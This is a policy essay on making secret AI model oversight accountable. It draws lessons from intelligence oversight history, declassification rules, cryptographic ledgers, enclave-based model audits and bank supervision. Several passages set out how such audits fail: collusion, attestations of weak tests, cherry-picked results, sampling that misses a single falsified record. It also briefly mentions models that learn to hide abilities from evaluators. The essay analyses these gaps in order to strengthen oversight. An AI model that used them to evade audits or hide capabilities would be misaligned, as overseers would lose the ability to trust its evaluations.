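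The surveillance court's rule for appointing advocates would work badly for AI, because most of the mistakes are likely to be about facts, such as whether the testers got the best performance out of a model. The court approved the Page applications without an advocate for much the same reason. It would have needed hundreds of advocates a year to cover every application. Liu expects the proposed federally funded centres to do only 15 to 30 model evaluations a year at first, so an agency could appoint an advocate for each one.

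The Inspector General's reviews suggest that an advocate needs to see more than the agency's summary. In AI oversight, the advocate should be able to read the raw test records, question the testers and ask for another test. A lawyer would need an engineer's help to do this, but each extra person who sees the material makes a leak slightly more likely.

The British restriction on contact would do less harm here, since the advocate has no client who might supply an alibi. But the advocate could miss something that outside experts know, such as a cheap technique that makes models of this kind much better at hacking. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing the gist of the safety argument before it decides. For example, it might say that the model failed to break into a defended network because it couldn't keep track of a long attack. Researchers could then send the advocate reasons to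 doubt that explanation without seeing the tests. Public summaries usually come out after a decision, when such advice is less useful.

The surveillance court's advocates can appeal only if the judges who ruled against them refer the question to a higher court. In AI, a week's delay usually does much less harm than a release that nobody can undo, so it would make sense to let an advocate who objects to a release ask for a short second review by different people. Under the federal framework's 30-day limit, the advocate would have to start when the testing does, and developers might stop volunteering their models if appeals often caused delays. To limit those delays, officials could allow the advocate one appeal per model and set a deadline for deciding it.

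An advocate who loses should be able to publish a dissent that gives a general reason, much as the biosecurity board published its dissenters' views on bird flu. An agency could check the dissent for dangerous details, but it shouldn't be able to block the whole thing or change its conclusion. If even the general reason were too sensitive, the agency could still publish the number of decisions that an advocate had opposed. A low number might mean that the decisions were good or that the advocates were timid, and readers would need to see some of the arguments to tell which.

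## Publishing the record years later

In 1975 and 1976 the Senate's Church Committee published secrets from decades of intelligence files, which is largely why the surveillance court exists. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee released part of its study of the CIA's secret prisons. Both investigations let the public compare what officials had done with what they had told their overseers at the time.

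### What the Church Committee published

In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies, and chose Frank Church of Idaho to lead the work. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the committee interviewed some 800 people and went through 110,000 documents in 16 months, mostly behind closed doors. Among other things, it found that:

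- the army and later the NSA had been getting Americans' international telegrams from three companies since 1945, in a programme called SHAMROCK
- the FBI had tried to disrupt and discredit civil rights and anti-war groups, and had targeted Martin Luther King
- the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba
- the CIA had spent a decade working against the Chilean socialist Salvador Allende, first as a candidate and then as president.

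President Gerald Ford tried to stop the committee from publishing its report on assassinations. In his *Letter to the Chairman and Members of the Senate Select Committee* (Ford, 1975), he pointed out that he had given Congress the material so it could pass new laws and the Justice Department could prosecute people. He said publication would add nothing except "grievous damage" to the country. His argument is a fairly good statement of the case for closed oversight. Church replied that people can correct their government's mistakes only if somebody tells them about them. The committee removed some CIA officers' names and released the report on 20 November 1975, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2025), a nonprofit research group.

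The committee had already overruled Ford that month, over SHAMROCK. Britt Snider, who investigated the programme for the committee, recalls in a memoir published by the CIA that the attorney general came in person to ask the senators not to name the telegraph companies. The committee voted to name them anyway, largely along party lines.

It's hard to say how much damage publication did. Snider had feared that companies would stop helping the intelligence agencies, but he found that they kept helping, with more lawyers and written agreements. Critics also linked the investigations to the murder of the CIA's station chief in Athens that December, though the committee hadn't named him.

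The benefits are easier to find. Ford banned political assassination by government employees in February 1976. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee that year, the House followed in 1977, and the surveillance court came soon after. Snider, writing 23 years after the investigation, thought it had made the NSA "especially scrupulous" about Americans' messages. He was the CIA's inspector general by then, so he knew the subject well but wasn't a complete outsider. The effect may have worn off, because a few years later the NSA began the collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed.

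Even this investigation published only part of what it found. The CIA's director, William Colby, offered to cooperate on the Chile report if the committee held no public hearing and issued no public report on any other covert action. Four more case studies, including ones on Congo, Indonesia and Laos, are still secret half a century later, according to another collection from the National Security Archive (2025). Officials also hid records from the committee itself: transcripts of Henry Kissinger's phone calls about Chile, and evidence that the CIA had paid $35,000 in hush money to the killers of a Chilean general. More than 50,000 pages of the committee's own files came out only after Congress passed a law on the Kennedy assassination in 1992, as AARC's *Church Committee* notes.

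### The Senate report on CIA detention

The CIA held and interrogated terrorism suspects in secret prisons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate Intelligence Committee, one of the bodies that the Church investigation had produced, began studying the programme in 2009. To get the files, it agreed in advance that any report would be as highly classified as the most secret document it drew on. It also agreed to send any public version to the CIA for review (Judge Cornelia Pillard, *Musgrave v. Warner*, 2024), so the agency under investigation would get the first chance to decide what the public could read about it.

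The committee's staff worked on CIA computers in a building the agency leased. They found an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported findings the agency was disputing. In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the staff had got the review. The agency's director, John Brennan, at first dismissed the accusation that it had done so. He apologised in July, after the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. A board that Brennan appointed later recommended no punishment.

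The two sides also fought over redactions. In August 2014 the administration returned the summary with about 15% blacked out, and Feinstein refused to publish it because the redactions removed evidence for the findings. Four months of negotiation reduced this to about 7%. The committee also wanted to give CIA officers pseudonyms so that readers could see when the same person appeared in several episodes, but was mostly unsuccessful.

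The public version came out on 9 December 2014. It runs to more than 700 pages, including the dissents, while the full report has 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes. The committee found that the CIA had used brutal methods at badly run prisons, had lost track of some detainees, and had repeatedly given Congress and the Justice Department inaccurate information. It also concluded that the methods had produced no useful intelligence about imminent threats.

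The CIA admitted managing the programme badly but denied systematically misleading anyone. It maintained that information from the detainees had helped stop attacks, though Brennan said nobody could know whether the harsh methods had produced it. The committee had approved the report by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The Republicans who voted against it disputed its conclusion about intelligence and complained that the staff hadn't interviewed the CIA officers involved.

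Readers got all three accounts, which is more than they get from most secret oversight. But most of the documents cited in the footnotes are still classified, so outsiders usually can't find out which account is right about a particular plot.

### What happened to the full report

Feinstein sent the full report to several agencies so that they could learn from it. But according to a court filing quoted by the Center for Victims of Torture, the Justice and State departments hadn't opened their copies six weeks later, and the State Department had marked its envelope "Do Not Open, Do Not Access".

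In January 2015 the Republican Richard Burr took over the committee and asked for all the copies back. Most agencies eventually complied. President Barack Obama kept one in his presidential records, closed for the full 12 years the law allows, according to The Intercept's *Obama Will Preserve Senate Torture Report in His Presidential Library* (2016). Federal judges ordered officials to preserve other copies for the cases of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

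People who requested the report couldn't get it from agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, because an appeals court ruled in 2016 that it belonged to Congress, which the Act doesn't cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archivist Won’t Call “Torture Report” a Permanent Record* reports that the national archivist declined to designate it a federal record that agencies must keep. A journalist then asked the Senate committee for the report, but in 2024 Judge Pillard held that the Constitution protects congressional committees from being forced to hand over such reports.

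More of the history keeps coming out by other routes. In November 2026 *The New York Times* obtained FBI records through a lawsuit, including a former CIA translator's account of seeing a man he called Bahir on a board tilted down into water. The CIA had told the Senate that it waterboarded only three men, none of them at the Afghan prison where the translator apparently worked (The Jerusalem Post's *New records reveal extent of CIA detainee waterboarding after September 11*). If he was right, even investigators with access to millions of pages of CIA files had an incomplete account.

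### What the overseers had known

In both cases a few members of Congress knew something at the time. Before 1975, small subcommittees were supposed to watch the CIA. In 1973 the agency's director offered to brief John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, on a major operation. Stennis told him to go ahead with the operation but added, "I don't want to know" (*Church Committee Created*). According to a book review published by the CIA, the historian David Barrett found no record of the agency briefing Congress in advance on a specific covert action until the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

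SHAMROCK is a worse example, because the overseers did get a warning. In 1948 the defence secretary told the chairmen of the Senate and House judiciary committees about the programme and asked them to make the companies' cooperation clearly legal. The bill never reached a vote, partly because the Defense Department didn't want a public debate. SHAMROCK carried on for 27 years without the law. Snider learned about the meeting only in 1976, from papers the government said it had just found.

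The permanent committees were meant to fix this, but the CIA told only their leaders about the harsh interrogations in 2002 and did not tell the full Senate committee until 2006. In February 2003 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA urging it not to destroy a videotape of an interrogation. The CIA destroyed the tapes two years later. Nancy Pelosi, another committee leader, later disagreed with the CIA about whether it had told her in 2002 that it was already waterboarding someone.

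"Congress was briefed" may mean that one person heard a partial account and could do little about it. Later publication helps because it puts the overseers under scrutiny too. A senator who expects people to read the minutes has a reason to ask questions and write the answers down.

### How future exposure might restrain officials now

The political scientist Michael Colaresi gives the most developed argument that later disclosure can justify secrecy now. He made it in a 2012 article and then in a book, *Democracy Declassified* (2014). It goes roughly like this:

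1. Some security policies work only if they are secret, so leaders need the power to hide information.
2. Leaders can use the same power to hide incompetence or abuse, and citizens can't tell which they are getting.
3. Citizens who suspect abuse become less willing to support or pay for the policy.
4. If bodies that the leader doesn't control will reveal the record later, abusing secrecy becomes riskier today.
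5. Citizens who know this can reasonably give the leader more support, before they have seen the record.

The fourth step is essential because a leader can break a promise of openness. Colaresi therefore looks for legislatures with real investigative powers, freedom of information laws that cover national security, and a free press.

*A Boom with Review* (Colaresi, 2012) builds a dataset of these institutions in democracies and compares it with how the countries fared in international disputes. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank sports teams. The model gives each side a strength and estimates the chance that one beats the other. If the strengths are *a* and *b*, the first side wins with probability e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*). Two equal sides each have a 50% chance. If oversight added 0.5 to the strength of one of them (an invented figure), its chance would rise to about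 62%.

Colaresi found that democracies with national security oversight were more likely to win disputes than democracies without it, and could expect to inflict more enemy casualties. In the book he also links retrospective oversight to higher military spending and more public support for military action.

These results are good evidence against the view that oversight makes a country weak, but weaker evidence that it makes officials behave. Colaresi measured oversight institutions, public support and success in disputes, but not the steps between them. A third factor, such as a competent civil service, could explain both good oversight and success. When Bell and Machain (2018) examined the theory in *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*, they knew of no empirical support for the claim that countries with more retrospective oversight can keep more secrets in a crisis. A policy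 can also win wars and public support even if officials were not entitled to pursue it.

Helga Hernes, who once headed Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, says in her review of the book that most citizens and politicians don't much want to know about secret operations. This is a different problem for the fifth step, which needs at least some people to notice whether the records are ever published.

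### Why the threat can fail

The destroyed CIA tapes are an awkward case for Colaresi's theory. One official told the FBI that many people at the agency worried that President George W. Bush's successor might release the tapes and put officers and their families in danger. These officials expected later exposure, as the theory requires, but the CIA destroyed about 100 tapes.

The threat of exposure also depends on whether a penalty follows. According to the same FBI records, Bush's chief of staff said the president had told him that the only person he couldn't pardon was himself. CIA officers could take this as a promise of protection. Democracy Now! reports in *Ex-Contractor’s Testimony Suggests CIA Tortured More Prisoners Than It Admitted* (2026) that nobody has faced criminal charges over the torture or the apparent cover-up.

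Delay weakens the penalty further. Suppose an official has a 20% chance of leaving government each year. The chance that the official is still in government when the record comes out is 80% after one year, 33% after five and less than 0.4% after 25. People care about their reputations after they leave, so the penalty shrinks less than these percentages do. But Ford could tell the Church Committee that its assassination findings concerned only past administrations.

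Officials can also release only the flattering parts of a record. In 1975 the Ford White House cut an 86-page section on assassination plots from its own commission's report on the CIA, according to History News Network's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report in 1975*. Readers of the published version would have had no way to know what was missing.

Tobias Gibson, another political scientist, admires Colaresi's book but thinks Congress needs to examine secret policies as they happen. In Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014), he also warns against adding more overseers, since each may leave the work to the others. He thinks Colaresi overlooks inspectors general, who work inside the agencies. Gibson is right that a report published in 2014 didn't help a man held in a secret prison in 2002. Colaresi would have to reply that the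 prospect of such a report protects future prisoners, and it's too early to tell whether it has.

### The 25-year rule

In principle, most American government secrets have an expiry date. Under Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, an official who classifies a document must name a date or event when the secrecy ends. The default is 10 years, and officials can choose up to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them.

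Nine exemptions cover information that would, for example, identify a human source, help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction, damage American codebreaking or reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure. To use one, an agency needs approval from a panel of officials from several agencies. Exempt records can stay secret for 50 years, and some for 75. Anyone can ask for an earlier review of a particular document, but the agency that made it answers first.

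People also may not be able to read a record on the day it is automatically declassified. If it contains several agencies' secrets, each agency may need to check it first. When Obama signed the order, the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages, which he told officials to clear by the end of 2013.

The rule is poorly suited to AI oversight. The federal testing framework is dated 31 July 2026, so its automatic release would come at the end of 2051, and the exemptions for codebreaking and infrastructure might well delay it further. The rule doesn't cover records without permanent historical value, which agencies can eventually destroy. Raw test logs might be put in that category. The rule also doesn't cover files that belong only to a private company or a reviewer such as METR.

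### A schedule for AI records

Because a model may be out of date within months, much of its file could be published far sooner. The schedule below is an illustration, not an existing rule or a published proposal.

| Record | When it could come out | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, kinds of test, dissents, reviewers' conflicts of interest | One year after the decision | Officials may still be negotiating with the developer |
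| Scores and pass mark | One year, or when a new test replaces the old one | Developers could aim just below the mark |
| Security flaws in the model or the company | Once the developer has fixed them | Thieves could use them |
| Emails and drafts behind the decision | Five years | Officials may write less candidly |
| Test questions | When testers stop using them, with a review at five years | Publication spoils the test |
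| Details that would help somebody make a weapon | No fixed date; outside review every five years | The danger outlasts the model |

The last row matters because a model can become obsolete while the recipe in its test file stays dangerous. The first row matters more for trust, because the same officials would usually still be in their jobs after one year, and releasing the record then could affect how they treat the next model. Some secret work already has deadlines this short, such as the 180-day rule for the surveillance court's opinions.

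Some of these triggers are events, which the current order already allows. It would be useful to add another event: if a model that overseers had cleared went on to cause serious harm, the reasons for clearing it should be published within a few months. A court or an auditor who answers to Congress could decide whether the harm was serious enough. The agency shouldn't, because it would be deciding whether to expose itself. Everything outside the last row should also have a final publication date, because officials can always argue that an event hasn't happened yet.

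The agency shouldn't hold the only copy either. The CIA could destroy its tapes because it controlled them, while copies of the Senate report survived Burr's recall because a president and several judges had them. An AI overseer could deposit its file with the National Archives and a court on the day of the decision, along with a cryptographic commitment that would later prove nobody had altered it. More copies increase the risk of theft, so the weapon details should stay in one secure place, with only a description of them in the deposited file.

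Developers would also have to keep their own records. California's five-year rule is slightly too short, because a developer could delete its unredacted documents the day after the five years end, leaving nothing to release under a five-year schedule. A law could require developers to keep the material until the release date has passed. It should also state who owns the deposited file and who can order its release, since the Senate report has survived for 12 years without being opened to the public.

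## Cryptographic checks on a secret process

A secret file deposited with a court helps outsiders only after someone opens it, which may take years. Cryptography can let them check some things much sooner, such as whether a secret data request matches a judge's secret order. The most detailed design is for surveillance orders in American criminal cases, and researchers have started using related methods in AI evaluations.

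### Four tools

A cryptographic commitment is a short code made from a document. It reveals nothing about the document, but lets the document's author prove later what it contained. For example, an agency could publish a commitment to a test result today and release the result in five years, and anyone could then confirm that the result hadn't changed.

Commitments usually use a hash function, which turns any file into a fixed-length string that changes completely if a single letter of the file changes. The author adds a long random number to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the result was either "pass" or "fail" could hash both words and see which one matched.

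A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an investigator could prove that the email address in a request to Google is the one a judge approved, without revealing the address.

Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. A group of courts could use it to work out how many orders they had issued in total, and no court would learn another's count.

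Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. This method relies on the chip as well as on mathematics, so its users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### A public ledger for sealed orders

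American investigators can get a court order requiring a technology company to hand over a suspect's data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company from telling the suspect. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget about many of them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed giving each order a public cover sheet with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

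Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that could give the public more assurance than a cover sheet while revealing less. It works like this:

1. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, which people can add to but not edit. The judge also posts the date when the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request, and a zero-knowledge proof that the request is consistent with a judge's order.
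3. The company checks the request against the ledger and hands over the data. It posts its own commitment, and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge for the order and check it against the original commitment.
5. Every few months the courts use multiparty computation to publish joint statistics, such as the number of orders for data from Google.

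The main advantage over a cover sheet is that these steps are linked. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so the company would have good reason to refuse it.

The statistics are harder to organise, because there are about 900 federal judges and they won't all be online at once. Each judge therefore splits a figure into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts. Suppose there were only three appeals courts. A judge with 7 orders might split that into 50, −61 and 18, and a judge with 4 orders might split that into −20, 33 and −9. Each court adds up the shares it receives. The three results are 30, −28 and 9, which add up to the correct total of 11 orders, although no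 court has seen the 7 or the 4. In the full design, each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts keeps its shares secret.

Courts can also choose to reveal less. In a quiet district, news that a particular judge had approved surveillance might be enough to warn a gang, so the judge could post on behalf of the whole region. An agency could prove that its request matched one of the last 1,000 orders without showing which one.

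### How fast it ran

Frankle and colleagues built the statistics and three basic kinds of proof, and tested them on a computer with 16 processor cores.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges through twelve appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Add up figures from 300 judges who all take an equal part | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
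| Check a proof that a request matches one particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Check a proof that a request matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |

Each proof takes up only 287 bytes. More complicated statistics took longer, and counting the judges who had issued more than a certain number of orders could take tens of minutes, but that hardly matters for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

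These were laboratory tests on random data. The researchers simulated the judges on one machine and began timing the twelve-court calculation only after the courts had received their shares. Real courts would be slower, but speed is unlikely to stop them from using the system.

### What the ledger can't guarantee

According to the paper, technology alone can't make the ledger match what really happened, so the system relies partly on the participants to watch each other. If an agency posts one request on the ledger but sends the company a different one, the company can report it to the judge. The agency can report a dishonest company in the same way.

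This fails if the agency and the company work together, because they could post nothing or post lies that match. The paper proposes that when the data turns up as evidence in a trial, the judge should ask whether the ledger has the proper records. That helps in ordinary criminal cases, but the paper also suggests using its system for the secret surveillance court, an idea Goldwasser and Park had explored earlier in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. Much of the data from national security surveillance never reaches a trial, so the final check is missing where the secrecy is greatest, and it would be missing from most AI oversight too.

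The system also relies on judges to post their orders. Somebody must use random numbers to generate the keys for making and checking the proofs, then destroy the numbers, because anyone who kept them could "prove" false statements. The authors suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together. The keys are then safe if at least one institution behaves properly.

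Attackers can also copy a public ledger and keep it until they have computers powerful enough to uncover what it hides. The paper recommends commitments whose contents no amount of computing power can reveal. The drawback is that somebody who broke the underlying mathematics could pass off a different document as the original. Designers have to take this risk more seriously because AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, and the public still doesn't know which algorithms are affected.

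Even if all of this works, a valid proof can accompany a bad decision. The proof can show that the FBI asked for the data a judge approved, but not that the FBI told the judge the truth. It would not have revealed the errors in the applications to monitor Carter Page.

### Testing a model without seeing it

An AI overseer could use a ledger in a similar way. If an agency committed to its danger threshold and to every model's score, it could then prove that each model it had labelled dangerous scored above the threshold and that every other model scored below it. Outsiders would know that no company had received an easier threshold, and developers still couldn't aim just below the threshold without knowing it. The 2018 system proves only that two hidden items match, but the paper describing it mentions "less than" as a natural extension.

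The agency could still enter a false score. Confidential computing makes this harder, because the machine that runs the test also certifies the result. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The developer and the evaluator each check that the hash matches the software they agreed to run. If it does, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test, so the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never gets a copy of the model.

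*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at Cambridge, in which an enclave runs the test and publishes the result with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The team tried three standard tests on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had to compress to fit. The prototype ran at fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost.

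Graphics chips with enclaves have since made this much more practical. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, put the overhead at under 5%. They worked with AVERI, an AI auditing institute, to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia chip. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private test in the same way. An earlier trial with the British institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data.

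The Google pilot shows that a company will accept this arrangement for a commercial model, but the pilot's guarantees were weaker than the full design's. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the attestation. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything that ran, because removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild some of the software to confirm its hash. The paper discloses these problems and defers them to future work.

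So far this mostly protects ordinary question-and-answer tests. Many evaluators also want to look inside the model, for example to find an ability it has learned to hide. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe an intermediate level of access that lets an outsider run any analysis on the model but not copy it. They propose combining enclaves with supervised visits and legal agreements.

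According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for this kind of access, the secure hardware is ready, but somebody still has to build and test the software that would let evaluators examine a model's workings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist. Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck in early trials of enclaves was legal agreements and code review, not computing power. An enclave doesn't oblige a company to let anyone in, so reviewers such as METR would still need an invitation.

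### What an attestation proves

An attestation can prove that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, but not that the test was any good. If the questions are too easy, or the evaluator gives up before finding a prompt that works, the enclave will still certify the useless result. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff judged the model's answers, and an attestation can't prove that their judgements were sound.

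A cryptographic commitment can help a little. The agency could show the secret test to several cleared experts with different views, and each could use the hash to confirm that this was the test the agency had used.

A true result can also mislead if the developer chose it from many. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best. Each of those results could have had a valid attestation. Recording every test on the ledger before it starts would help by making missing results visible.

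An attestation alone does not show that the model tested is the model in use. Schnabl and colleagues offer an optional extra step in which the model that answers the public also runs in an enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the test record. Each user can then get a proof that the answer came from the tested model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar service, already sold by Microsoft, that publishes a checkable list of the approved models and standing instructions.

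The hash changes completely whether the developer fixes a trivial fault or removes a safeguard. A company that updates its model every week would need a new test every week, or somebody would have to decide which changes don't matter. The Cambridge prototype had a version of this problem. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics chip, so a certificate for one is only approximate evidence about the other.

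### Opening a random sample

Commitments also help a judge who is allowed to read some of the files but doesn't have time to read them all. Suppose an overseer posts commitments to 200 findings and later falsifies 10 of the findings. The judge picks some findings at random, gets the files from the overseer and checks them against the ledger, where a falsified file won't match its commitment.

If there are *N* findings, *F* of them falsified, and the judge opens *n*, the chance of missing every falsified one is

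P = C(*N* − *F*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If the judge opens 20, this is C(190, 20) ÷ C(200, 20). An easier way to calculate it is to take the falsified findings one at a time and ask whether each is among the 180 that stay closed:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

So the judge has about a 34% chance of missing all ten. Opening 60 reduces it to about 2.6%.

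| Findings opened | Chance of missing all 10 falsified findings | Chance of missing a single falsified finding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 90% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 50% |

Sampling is good at catching an overseer who falsifies records routinely, but as the last column shows, one who changes a single crucial result will probably go undetected. The judge should therefore always open the findings behind irreversible decisions, such as letting the public download a model, and sample the rest.

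The overseer must not know in advance which findings the judge will choose, and a refusal to open one should count as a failure. The check detects only changes made after the commitment. If the overseer wrote down a false score on the first day, the file will still match, and the judge would have to order a new test to discover that the score was false. But the public can learn how many files matched without seeing any of them, and the judge can run the check within weeks of a decision.

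### Who can check the mathematics

Few citizens can check a zero-knowledge proof. Eli Ben-Sasson, who helped invent the kind of proof that the 2018 system uses, says of cryptographers that "Nobody has a clue what we do" (Ben-Sasson, 2026, in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). Most people who rely on the proof are therefore trusting cryptographers and chip makers instead of the overseer. O'Neill's complaint about evidence that non-experts can't use seems to apply.

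Experts can also be hard to consult when the public needs them. After the NSA's warning about encryption in December 2026, Soghoian wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers had largely gone quiet. As he understood it, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to information if they spoke.

The best reply is that a public proof doesn't depend on any particular expert. Anyone with the skill can check it, including people at a rival company or in a foreign government who have a motive to find mistakes. If outsiders can rebuild the software, one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should come from surviving this kind of scrutiny. Goldwasser has an interest in the matter, since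 she helped create the 2018 system and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the events of that week support her. Outside cryptographers could assess the attack that Anthropic had published, while the silent experts Soghoian describes said nothing about weaknesses that nobody had published.

Even when a computer can check a proof, it often takes a human expert to tell whether the theorem states the right thing, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. An official might present a proof that a request matches an order as proof that the agency obeyed the law, which is a much broader claim. A lawyer or journalist could catch that without following the mathematics.

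The reply is less convincing for hardware. The lowest layers of an enclave's software are secret, so rival experts can't rebuild them, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips, so that anyone faking a result would have to compromise all of them. But then compromising just one chip would be enough to leak the model or the questions. An overseer testing whether a model helps with bioweapons might reasonably prefer to trust one manufacturer.

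## Overseers whose successes cannot be seen

A cryptographic check can show that an overseer hasn't altered its records, but most people want to know whether the overseer makes them safer. Output legitimacy depends on results, and the best result an AI overseer can achieve is preventing a disaster. A year without a disaster looks the same whether the overseer prevented one, got lucky or was guarding against a danger that was never very large. Bank examiners and intelligence agencies have had this problem for decades.

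### How much a quiet year proves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster is 5% a year if the overseer is useless and 2.5% if it's effective. The public doesn't know which kind of overseer it has. Five years then pass without a disaster.

1. Under a useless overseer, the chance of five quiet years is 0.95^5, or about 77%.
2. Under an effective one, it is 0.975^5, or about 88%.
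3. The quiet years therefore favour the effective overseer by a factor of 0.88 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.14.

Someone who started out 50% confident that the overseer is effective should now be about 53% confident. A disaster is twice as likely in any given year under a useless overseer as under an effective one, so a single disaster would change the same person's confidence much more, from 50% to 33%.

| What the public sees | Chance if overseer is useless | Chance if overseer is effective | Belief that it's effective, starting from 50% |
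|---|---|---|---|
| 5 quiet years | 77% | 88% | 53% |
| 10 quiet years | 60% | 78% | 56% |
| 27 quiet years | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| A disaster in the first year | 5% | 2.5% | 33% |
| 5 quiet years, then a disaster | 3.9% | 2.2% | 36% |

It takes about 27 quiet years to offset the evidence from one disaster, and more than a century of them to raise confidence that an overseer is effective from 50% to 95%. Quiet years are even weaker evidence when disasters are rarer. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.1% under an ineffective overseer and 0.05% under an effective one, five quiet years would raise the odds that the overseer is effective by a factor of only 1.0025, but one disaster would still halve them.

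People can also be too harsh after a failure. With the original numbers, even an effective overseer has a 12% chance of at least one disaster in five years and a 40% chance in twenty, so a disaster alone is fairly weak evidence of incompetence. An inquiry can provide much stronger evidence, such as a finding that the overseer had ignored a warning.

So an overseer can have output legitimacy, meaning that it does protect people, long before anyone has good grounds to believe it. Waiting for a track record won't help much, so the overseer needs other evidence of its results. The experience of bank supervisors suggests what that evidence could be.

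### Why examiners keep their ratings secret

Bank examiners rate banks on their risks, management and finances. *Supervisory Developments*, published by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank and one of several bank supervisors, describes these ratings as confidential. Another supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), gives two main reasons for secrecy in a proposed rule from August. News of a bad rating could drive away customers and investors and even start a run, so the warning might cause the failure it was meant to prevent. Banks and examiners would also be less candid with each other if they expected the public to read what they wrote.

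The first reason no longer applies once a bank has closed, since nobody can start a run on it. But under the OCC's rules, examination reports stay confidential even then. Only the argument about candour supports this rule, and it's the weaker of the two because officials in almost any job could make it.

The OCC thinks its current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and make the agency harder to hold to account. Under the proposal, it would release any requested record at least 25 years old unless a legal exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold it. The OCC argues that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will be out of date. That makes release safe, but it also leaves hardly anyone to hold responsible. The agency also asked whether it should publish old ratings without a request, perhaps as totals or without the banks'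 names, and how old they should be. It took comments until 5 October.

In June, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed letting banks share confidential findings about them more widely, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). Most of the proposal covers sharing with other businesses, such as a possible merger partner or a service provider. This would help a bank's business partners much more than its depositors. One exception could be useful to the public, because it would let nonprofit groups collect findings from many banks and publish anonymised totals. But the banks would choose whether to take part, and the groups could include trade associations that lobby for them, so the totals might come mostly from banks with a grievance.

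The OCC also wants to stop merger contracts from referring to examiners' findings, because it worries that examiners would face pressure to change a finding that hindered a deal. AI overseers could face similar pressure if a test result determined whether a developer could sell its model to the government.

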